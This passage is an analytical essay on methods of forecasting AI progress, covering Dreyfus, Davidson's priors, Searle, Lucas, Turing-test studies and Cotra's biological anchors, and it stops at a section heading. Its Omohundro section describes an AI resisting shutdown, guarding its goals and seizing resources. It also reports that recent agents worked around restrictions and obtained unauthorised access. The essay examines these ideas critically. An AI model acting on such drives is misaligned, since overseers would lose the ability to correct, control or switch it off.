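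By 2026 digital computers have passed most of the limits Dreyfus set. In a table of mental activities, he listed riddles, translation that depends on context, and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns as closed to them. Computers now do all of these routinely. He expected only slight progress in chess, go, and proofs in those parts of mathematics where no mechanical procedure can settle every question. Computers now beat every human player at both games. Simon's prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem has also come true, nearly sixty years late, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find. Dreyfus's doubts have held up best for badly defined problems, where part of the job is to work out what the problem is, as in METR's unsuccessful attempt to have AI models design evaluations.

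Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day, which relied on explicit rules and symbols. On this more generous reading, Dreyfus was right about much more, because the systems that now translate and converse are neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus observed that people also learn such skills from examples and use them without following rules. He also quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer in which no single component has a simple, easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. But these networks run on digital chips, so Dreyfus was wrong to advise waiting for a non-digital machine.

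The comparison with alchemy contributed little to what Dreyfus got right. His successful predictions came from the recent history of AI and from a detailed study of why particular programs failed, which is closer to Kahneman's inside view. The comparison also gave him the idea of a fixed barrier that no amount of work at the same level could overcome, which turned out to be wrong.

Readers of *AI prediction case study 2*, a version of the Dreyfus study posted on an online forum, argued over how much credit Dreyfus deserves. One compared him with a program that is meant to sort items into classes A and B but always answers A. If 75% of the items are A, the program is right 75% of the time, but nobody can learn anything from it. Similarly, the reader argued, Dreyfus said no to everything, so he was bound to be right while progress was slow. Someone replied that Dreyfus had also explained correctly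 why the programs of 1965 would fail, which a program that always answers A can't do. This seems a good defence of his report, though it doesn't make him a good forecaster in general.

### Growth revolutions and accelerating returns

Dreyfus compared AI with a single failed project. Other writers have compared it with the largest changes in history.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2008 that humanity has gone through four transformations: the growth of the brain, then hunting, farming and industry. He treats them as one class and uses their timing to estimate when the next will arrive and how fast it will go. He argues that the next will be AI, or at least emulations, which are software copies of human brains. This pattern rests on very few cases, since four transformations have only three gaps between them.

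Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns groups even more together, treating biological evolution, technology and computing as one accelerating process. He used the law to predict computing power in 2019, and his estimate was too high. Armstrong and colleagues searched for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed the law and found none.

Nobody can test either pattern the way Green and Armstrong tested analogies about conflicts. There is only one human history, so nobody can count how often four revolutions led to a fifth.

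### The counterfactual resiliency test

Armstrong and colleagues devised a substitute for such a trial. The tester imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the claimed pattern would still have appeared. If it wouldn't, either the pattern is an accident, the tester is wrong about what could have happened, or the pattern depends on an unstated condition.

They think Hanson's series is a poor basis for prediction. A different climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few regions and changed when hunting and farming began. The ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution, though probably a slower one, and without large coal reserves Europe might have started its own much later. Accidental features of modern society could also make AI much easier or harder to build. If so, the dates could have been different in many ways, and there is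 little reason to expect the next one to fit the pattern.

Kurzweil's law does worse because it covers more. A meteor impact, a change in the sun's output or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or even billions of years. A second, deadlier Black Death might have destroyed the European nations before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can also lose technologies they once had, as happened in Tasmania. Anyone who believes the law fixed the pace of all this has to reject much of accepted planetary science, biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues reject the law instead, and call it a literary device.

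Moore's law passes the test more easily. Provided technological civilisation survived the last fifty years, it is hard to imagine a small change that would have stopped computers from improving exponentially. The growth has continued through changes in the underlying technology, so the loss of any one invention probably wouldn't have ended it. It may, however, depend on a free market. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, and some people argue that they didn't follow Moore's law. A forecaster who extends the law should therefore ask whether chip makers will still be competing. Kurzweil's law also does much better on the test if he applies it only to modern computing, but there it adds little to Moore's law.

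### Is the test fair?

The result depends on what the tester already believes about history. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that the Greeks could have industrialised. Somebody who thinks that industry needed a large population, cheap energy and centuries of accumulated technique would call this impossible, and then Hanson's series passes that part of the test. Nobody can run the experiment, so each side will trust its own imagination. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this to some extent, since they say the test is meant to find where people disagree, not to rule models out. But they also use it to conclude that Kurzweil's law is "almost certainly in error", partly because he isn't an expert on the subjects involved, so their conclusion relies on expert opinion as well as on the test.

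They also make an assumption in favour of Moore's law that they don't make for its rivals. They ask what would have happened to computing over about fifty years, assuming that technological civilisation endured. But they test Hanson's series against changes of climate and geography from prehistory onwards. If they assumed that humanity kept growing and spreading, fewer changes would undermine the series.

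The size of a change matters too. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, so an industrial revolution in ancient Greece would have shortened the farming era by only about a fifth, and a defender of Hanson could reasonably say that a rough pattern would still hold. But the industrial era would by now have lasted more than 2,000 years instead of about 250 without producing the next revolution, which would weaken the pattern far more.

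A pattern can also be accidental and still be useful for prediction. Suppose a shop has opened at nine every day for years. It could have opened at ten if the first owner had lived further away, so the pattern fails the test, but nine is still the best guess for tomorrow because the cause of the shop's hours persists from day to day. Hanson needs a similar reason why one revolution should determine the date of the next, and the test is useful mainly because it makes it obvious that this reason is missing.

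Passing the test shows that a trend didn't depend on luck in the past, but the trend may still be about to hit a physical limit.

### Turning the outside view into a formula

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to use the outside view without relying on any grand pattern. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He then asks how likely she should think it is that someone will succeed by the end of 2036.

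Davidson treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The mathematician Laplace found a rule for estimating such a chance. If every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after n failures in a row the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). After the 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, it is 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

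65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 16/81 chance of success by 2036, or about 20%.

Davidson rejects this answer because of its starting point. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too high for a problem as hard as this one. He therefore replaces the 1/2 with a smaller first-year chance, 1/X. In the version he prefers, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(X + n). With X = 300 and 64 failures, that is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is

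363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

so the chance of success by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The same steps give 16/(X + 79) for any X. A first-year chance of 1/X means roughly even odds of success within the first X years, which makes the numbers easier to interpret.

| First-year chance | Even odds of success within about | Chance of success from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% |
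| 1/50 | 50 years | 12% |
| 1/100 | 100 years | 9% |
| 1/300 | 300 years | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1,000 years | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3,000 years | 0.5% |

The long record of failure has little effect on the estimate. With X = 300, the chance of success within 16 years was 5.1% at the start and 4.2% after 64 years without success. Someone who already expected AI to take centuries learns little from a few failed decades. In this framework, a figure much below 5% has to come mainly from thinking in 1956 that AI would take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than from the failed decades that sceptics often cite as strong evidence against AI arriving soon.

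The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson tries counting each fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% when he counts by researchers' work, and to 15% when he counts by computing power. He combines the different versions, allows a 10% chance that such an AI is impossible, and gets about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

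If nobody has yet built such an AI, the simplest version counts the six years since 2020 as six more failures, and the chance of success in the ten years left before the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. This leaves out the progress made in those years, when AI systems learned to converse fluently, write software and prove famous theorems, and the Metaculus median for human-level AI moved to about 2033. Davidson presents his figures as a prior, a starting point that people should revise when they have other evidence, so he wouldn't defend 2.6% as a forecast. There is now so much other evidence that it determines most of the final answer, and the analogy contributes little.

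A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's model, called the model useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible chance of success. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts. He replies that this assumption is just one way to get a probability distribution over the total effort required, and that his results depend more on the inputs than on the model's form. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to choose those inputs.

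### The reference class problem

Davidson chooses the first-year chance by looking at reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. He settles on a chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thinks anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

AI belongs to both classes. A forecaster who thinks of it as a goal that thousands of capable people are working towards might expect such goals to take a century or less. If she thinks of it as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, she will choose a much larger X, because such changes have been rare. Within the limits Davidson sets, the chance of success by 2036 varies more than twentyfold, and the formula can't be used to decide which class is right.

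Every case belongs to many classes with different records, and the records don't show which class to use. This is called the reference class problem. In Kahneman's example, we have to guess the height of a woman who lives in New York. The average height of women in the city is a sensible guess. If we then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, we guess higher. Mothers of basketball centres are a better class than women in New York, but we have measured fewer of them. As we add details, the class shrinks until it contains only the woman, and we have no record to consult.

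The choice of class does little harm when all the reasonable classes give similar answers. Fox could have counted only Israeli teams or only large textbooks and would probably still have found that such projects take many years. AI is harder because sensible people have put it in classes with opposite records. In 1955 the Dartmouth organisers implicitly grouped intelligence with the problems they had already solved, and expected rapid progress. Ten years later Dreyfus grouped it with alchemy. Both comparisons had some basis but led to serious mistakes.

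In Green and Armstrong's study, relying on the single most similar case gave the right answer 46% of the time, while four ways of combining all the analogies were right only 39% or 40% of the time. This suggests that a forecaster should look for the closest match rather than average all the analogies. But the experts in the study were comparing disputes with other disputes, often ones they had lived through. To judge whether AI is more like flight, farming or alchemy, a forecaster has to decide which features of AI will determine how long it takes, which is much of what she hoped to learn from the analogy. Davidson openly sets the weights on his different versions by intuition, calls the choice of reference classes highly subjective, and expects other people who use his formula to get different answers.

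## Can a deductive argument predict anything about AI?

A deductive argument starts from premises such as a theorem of logic or a definition of rational choice, so it doesn't need the record of past events that trends and analogies start from. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion must be true of every AI that fits the premises.

Deductive arguments rarely produce dates, because their premises contain no rates. An engineer can prove that a bridge will collapse under more than 40 tonnes, but to predict when it will collapse, she would also need to know how quickly the traffic is getting heavier. Similarly, a proof that a machine could think wouldn't show when one will, although a proof that no machine can think would rule it out for every year. Impossibility claims like this are also hard to test, because a single thinking machine would refute them but no number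 of years without one would prove them.

### Finding the prediction and the missing premises

Armstrong and colleagues use two tools on arguments of this kind. The first is to derive a testable prediction by asking what we should expect to see if the argument is right. This can work even on very abstract philosophy. In 1974 Thomas Nagel argued that bats have experiences that people can never understand. Armstrong and Sotala imagine someone making a bat more intelligent and developing a common language with it. If Nagel is right, the person and the bat should at some point find that neither can convey to the other what its experience feels like.

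It is easy to misrepresent an argument when restating it as a testable claim. The first trick in Schopenhauer's guide to winning arguments is to stretch an opponent's claim as far as it will go while narrowing one's own. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of the claim and judging later whether it is true.

The second tool is to look for hidden assumptions, which are premises that the argument needs but its author never stated and perhaps never noticed. Experts often talk past each other because they disagree about one of these. Once they identify it, they can look for evidence on that point alone. Armstrong and Sotala warn that listing assumptions can turn an argument into a hundred pages of special cases, and suggest stopping when most parties agree that the listed assumptions are what they really disagree about.

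Both tools usually leave a prediction less certain or less sweeping than it first looked.

### Lucas and the sentence a machine can't prove

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that AI is impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves nothing false.
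2. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G in that system which is equivalent to "there is no proof of G in this system".
3. If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no proof of G, which makes G true.
4. A computer program amounts to a formal system, so there is a G that it can't prove.
5. A person can follow these steps and see that G is true.
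6. So no program is equivalent to a human mind.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that it's unclear how anyone could test this conclusion, because it puts no limit on what machines can do. A program could do every human job and prove the Riemann hypothesis without proving its own G. They use the intuition behind the argument to make a weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. This is much more likely to be true, but it doesn't specify how serious the problem will be, so even a minor difficulty that programmers quickly fixed would confirm it.

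The hidden assumptions are in steps 4 and 5. Nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human being, so we can't check whether people would recognise it as true. Armstrong and Sotala suggest in a footnote that, by definition, people couldn't recognise it. People also hold contradictory beliefs and carry on, whereas in most formal systems a single contradiction lets you prove anything. A real program also doesn't prove everything that follows from its axioms, since infinitely many statements do. Lucas therefore has to assume that a program running on a real machine behaves more like an ideal system that has already proved everything it can than like a person. This seems doubtful for current AI systems, which make mistakes and contradict themselves much as people do.

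Some later versions state more of their premises. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) elaborates a version by the physicist Roger Penrose, with the stated premise that the human is "sound", meaning that everything she asserts about arithmetic is true. Stating this premise makes it easier to dispute, since real mathematicians make mistakes. If defenders reply that the argument is about an idealised mathematician, it shows only that machines can't equal idealised mathematicians.

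### A theorem that excludes almost nothing

Bruce Edmonds based an argument on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1995. Roughly, these show that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose we see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. Of the eight possible strings, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch to the other digit" is right for the other four. Any other rule is also right for four of the eight, so no rule is better than guessing.

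Edmonds concluded that there is no universal intelligence, one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out AI, because, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, a program could still outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever meet. Those situations are a tiny share of all the possible ones. For example, if a series of digits records whether it rained on three successive days, and wet days tend to follow wet days, then "repeat the last digit" will be right more than half the time. The theorem still holds, but it is of almost no use for predicting which machines people will build.

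### A bolder impossibility claim

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) is much easier to test. They argued that, for mathematical reasons, nobody can program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". They wrote that there were no explicit mathematical models of dialogue to start from, and that systems that learn from data, though successful at translation, couldn't be extended to handle dialogue. They expected machines to manage it only in highly restricted contexts.

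Researchers have since run controlled versions of Turing's conversational test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with either a human or a machine and then say which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real humans more often. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a harder version, in which each judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time and had to pick the human. Nearly 500 people took part, and the models did best when the researchers told them to play a particular character.

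| System | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

A judge who couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a human would pick it as the human half the time. The actual judges picked it more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the humans did. Models can reportedly also pass as human in a 15-minute version of the test.

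This also works in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland gave the right verdict in 17 games and the wrong one in 16, and couldn't decide in three. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

Landgrebe and Smith's second reason, that learning systems couldn't be extended from translation to dialogue, now looks wrong, and open conversation with strangers is hardly a highly restricted context. They could reply that fifteen minutes of chat isn't dialogue in its full generality. But the more they rely on "full generality", the closer their claim comes to Edmonds's, which is hard to refute because it rules out so little.

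### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to some researchers' claim that programs that could answer questions about short stories literally understood them. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote one such program. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The program could work out that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although this isn't in the story.

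The philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. Without his knowing it, the batches contain a story, background information and questions, and the rules are a computer program. His answers eventually become as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. He does everything a computer would do when running the program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

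One common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Armstrong and colleagues list four assumptions that Searle's Chinese room argument depends on: the room shares the relevant properties of a computer program, our intuitions about the room are a good guide to programs, the man in the room only shuffles symbols, and people who speak Chinese do something more. Other philosophers reject some of these assumptions, so Searle's expertise can't settle the matter. One of the three authors thinks that people, too, may only shuffle symbols that evolution has matched to things in the world.

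Searle sets no limit on how machines might behave. He says explicitly that two systems could both pass the Turing test when only one of them understands. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions, mostly from the intuitions and side arguments that surround the thought experiment:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and grasping their meaning may help people to design better AI.
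2. Researchers who build AI from explicit rules and symbols are wrong to credit their simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind.

In 2014 they judged the first two correct, because the field had moved away from rules and symbols. That shift supports the second prediction but barely supports the first, since researchers can change their methods without help from philosophers. They also concede that the decline of the older approach doesn't vindicate Searle's argument. Even the second success is open to hindsight bias, because they extracted the prediction after they knew the approach had declined.

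### Brain-like parts against ordinary programs

Armstrong and colleagues thought it too early to judge the third prediction. They derived it by imagining two teams trying to pass the Turing test, one by programming an ordinary computer and the other by building a machine from brain tissue or something like it. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine could really understand anything. Armstrong and colleagues added their own premise that a machine that has understanding can simulate it more easily, so the second team should be more likely to pass.

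The machines that have now passed are language models running on ordinary digital chips. A defender of the prediction might count them for the second team because they are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain. Searle couldn't accept this, because he considered a simulated network of neurons to be one more program. When critics proposed simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagined a man operating a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought the right answers would come out without either the man or the pipes understanding Chinese.

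The first team therefore reached the goal first, but the prediction holds only if other things are equal, and the teams' resources weren't. Companies have spent enormous sums on language models, and nobody has made a comparable effort with brain-like parts. The tests can't show which team would have reached the goal first with equal resources.

They do cast doubt on the added premise. If language models understand nothing, as Searle's argument implies, a system can fool most judges without any understanding. Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, says the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers told it what sort of person to be, which suggests that a convincing manner matters a great deal. Real understanding might still make the test easier to pass, but it now seems less important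 than Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

### Is Searle bound by predictions he didn't make?

Armstrong and Sotala admit that the person who made an argument may reject the prediction others draw from it. They don't consider this a decisive objection, because a person's intuitive reasons for believing the argument are often reasons for believing the prediction too, even without a formal link.

That seems right as a way to get some use out of philosophy, but it doesn't commit Searle to the third prediction. That prediction follows only with the premise about simulating understanding, which he never stated and which fits badly with his view that behaviour doesn't reveal understanding. If the prediction fails, he can reject the premise and keep his argument, so he also gets little credit if it succeeds.

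Searle did make a more testable claim, about people. He wrote that if a robot behaved just as a human does, we would find it irresistible to believe that it had a mind, but that we would abandon this belief once we knew that a program produced the behaviour. The Turing tests are consistent with the first prediction. The second looks weaker, since many people who know that a chatbot is a program still credit it with thoughts and feelings. However, he may have meant only that we would be right to abandon the belief, and observing how people behave could not refute that.

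### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued directly about how machines would behave. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, identified "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, applies the argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

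1. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It doesn't matter what the goal is or how people built the robot.
2. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. It therefore has a strong reason to improve itself, and to study itself carefully first.
3. Later versions will also change themselves, so the robot needs to state its goal precisely to keep them on course. Omohundro expects it to use a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.
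4. A robot with a different utility function would pursue something else, so it has a reason to protect the one it has. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would even resist learning to value checkers, because it would then play less chess.
5. A robot that somebody has switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
6. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. The robot therefore has a reason to acquire more of them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts.

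In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) allows some exceptions to step 4, such as a machine that gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with step 5.

Step 3 depends on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that anyone whose choices don't maximise some expected utility can be exploited. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will pay for a ticket from each city to the one she prefers, and end up back where she began, with less money. Omohundro thinks that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove weaknesses like this before anyone could exploit them.

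### What could happen and what very likely would

Armstrong and colleagues split the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each step makes the machine better at achieving its goal and so is consistent with its original programming. Omohundro made the strong claim, which needs at least four more assumptions.

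People are possible counterexamples to Omohundro's argument. Many of us don't try to become more rational, and some turn down money and power. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. If an AI could have any motive that a human can, some AIs should also lack the drives Omohundro describes. So he has to assume either that typical advanced AIs will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that people would develop these drives if they became superintelligent.

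He also has to assume that becoming a strict utility maximiser is worthwhile for the machine. The full calculations would take too much computation, and if the machine left something it values out of its utility function, it might lose that thing permanently. Being exploitable in theory may also do very little harm in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but few go bankrupt by paying over and over to cycle through the same options. The case for step 3 is strongest where competitors are actively looking for weaknesses.

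A third assumption is that most utility functions lead to similar behaviour. Any series of actions maximises some function, since we can always invent one that gives those actions the highest score. A robot that lets people switch it off maximises a function that values doing so, so the theorem doesn't prove by itself that machines will protect themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think such general claims hold mainly for agents with fairly simple goals. They consider it reasonable, but unproven, that future AIs will fit this description.

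Finally, the drives have to be strong enough to override everything else. A machine's drive to get more computing power is harmless if the machine won't harm anybody to get it.

If each of these four assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The strong claim might still be true for some other reason, but this argument wouldn't justify calling it very likely.

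*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, disputes an earlier step in the argument. It argues that a chess program searches through chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. However much computing power the program had, its search would never include stealing more, because stealing isn't a chess move. This is a good objection to expecting the drives in a program like Deep Blue, but it applies much less to the kind of system Omohundro had in mind, which can plan actions in the wider world, including actions that affect the system itself.

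AI agents of 2025 and 2026 do act in the wider world, through computers and the internet. Some have worked around restrictions or obtained access that nobody had given them while carrying out ordinary tasks. This is direct evidence for the weak claim, at least the part about acquiring resources and treating barriers as problems to solve. It does little to support the strong claim, because many agents complete their tasks without doing this, and those that misbehave may have learned to do so in training rather than worked it out from their goals. Omohundro's proviso about counteracting the drives also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Developers train their models not to behave like this, so he could attribute good behaviour to the training, while a critic could say that the drives were never there.

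Critics of the thesis have often proposed easy ways to avoid the danger, and its proponents have then found flaws in them. Armstrong and colleagues also count this as support for the thesis. But the proponents were defending their own thesis, and a bad objection to a claim is only slight evidence that the claim is true. Armstrong and colleagues make a more useful suggestion when they propose treating Omohundro's robot as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. A designer can then ask how her system differs from the robot and whether the differences make it safer.

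### The price of a safer claim

Lucas's, Edmonds's and Omohundro's claims all became more believable as they became weaker. If one claim implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true, because it is true in every future where the first is, and possibly in others. Allowing those other futures also makes it less informative. "AI is impossible" rules out every future with AI, while "self-reference will cause problems" rules out only those in which self-reference causes none.

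Unlike the first two predictions, the third doesn't follow from Searle's argument. Armstrong and colleagues had to add a premise to get it, so it can be false even if Searle is right about understanding. The prediction is more informative than his argument about which machines will work, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

A weak claim can still be useful when a mistake would be serious. If a deductive argument shows that an AI could resist being switched off, its designer has a reason to test for this before she releases the system. To decide how much to spend on the tests, she also needs to know how likely the resistance is, which the argument doesn't establish.

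## Do explicit models of AI progress beat judgement?

Causal models can produce dates because they contain rates, which deductive arguments lack. In the abstract of their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues list among their lessons that models are superior to expert judgement. In the body, they write more cautiously that the best predictions are "probably" those from well-decomposed models, which split a problem into parts that people can estimate separately.

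Armstrong and colleagues base their claim that explicit models beat judgement mostly on research on other subjects. Shanteau found that experts judge better when a problem can be split into parts, and Grove found that mechanical rules beat professionals on average. The case studies add little support, because Armstrong and colleagues reject the most explicit model among them, Kurzweil's law.

The model they do praise is Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a brain and simulate it. They like its case for grind and its testable near-term claims. But its dates depend heavily on how much detail an emulation needs. If it only has to reproduce when each neuron fires, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which a million dollars would buy by about 2019. If it also has to follow the currents and voltages inside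 each cell, they put the figure at 10²² and the year at 2033. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, so the forecaster has to judge which one to assume.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is a much more ambitious model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the Open Philanthropy Project asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, she treated computing power as the main bottleneck and asked when somebody could afford enough of it to train such a system. The calculation has five steps:

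1. Computing needed. Cotra took the brain to do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that an equally capable machine would need about ten times as many. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train that machine with the methods of 2020.
2. Price. She expected the cost of an operation to halve about every two and a half years.
3. Budgets. She expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and the largest budget to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of US GDP.
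4. Algorithms. She expected better methods to halve the computing needed every two to three years.
5. Dates. For each year, she divided the budget by the price to get the affordable amount of computing, and asked how likely it was to be enough.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody knows how much training a machine needs. Cotra used six estimates, which she called anchors. One is based on a human lifetime. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second gives 10²⁴ operations. Another is based on evolution, and adds up the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. A third assumes that the machine has as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three scale up from existing neural networks, and differ in how long the machine must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds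 to years.

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights. Cotra put 65% on the three neural network anchors and 25% on the rest, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. No data determine these weights. The resulting forecast gave a probability for every year, with a median of about 2052.

### How the inputs compare with what happened

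Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds Cotra's premises impressively correct but her conclusion twenty years too late. She was right that companies would keep training larger neural networks and that this would produce a boom. Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so "too late" compares her date with later forecasts, not with an outcome, though few forecasters now defend a date in the 2050s.

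Step 4 is the most likely source of the error. Suppose the methods of 2020 needed 10³³ operations, ten billion times the 10²³ or so used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year. Ten billion is about 33 doublings. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, budgets double every two years and better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the gap closes by 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, which takes about 26 years. If better algorithms instead cut the requirement to a third each year, the gap closes by about 2.5 doublings a year, which takes 13 years. This calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on growth and the early jump in spending that she expected. One wrong rate can therefore move the date by more than a decade, even if everything else is right.

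Evidence from inside a leading company also supports this. Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 post that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the amount. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any training run. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments.

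At least one outsider has lowered his estimate of the computing used in training. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov writes that he had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, on the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and now thinks the number of chips may have been 25,000. He also points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more computing. If companies got the same capabilities from less computing than outsiders believed, better methods must account for more of the improvement, and Cotra's rate for algorithms was even further off than the outside estimates implied.

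Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in 2022. She has also underestimated progress in her shorter-term forecasts. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she suspected that it had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. By March, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November estimate of about a work week is at the top of her range. Her judgement was more accurate than the trend, but she didn't adjust far enough.

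### Objections to the anchors

In objections set out on Astral Codex Ten, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the brain's computing power is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive, because machines don't use computing power as brains do. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought that new methods would change the amount of computing needed in ways nobody could foresee.

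The comparison with watts seems unfair to Cotra, because neural networks get better with more computing power, and people who took that seriously in 2020 expected roughly what happened in the following years. But Yudkowsky was right about the model's weakness, since its largest known error concerns new methods.

A narrower complaint is that the evolution anchor, 10⁴¹, may not be the upper limit some readers have taken it to be. Cotra counted the computing inside animals' nervous systems but not the computing needed to simulate the world they lived in. Simulating a rich environment can take far more resources than storing text for a language model to read.

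Cotra's sense of a reasonable answer may also have influenced her inputs. In 2020 a median in the 2050s sounded bold but respectable. If she had entered a faster rate of algorithmic progress and got 2035, she might have looked harder for reasons to raise her estimate of the computing needed. This can happen to honest forecasters, because anyone who checks surprising results more carefully than expected ones will drift towards the expected answer. If it happened here, correcting the one bad input would not have produced a better forecast.

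### The timelines model behind AI 2027

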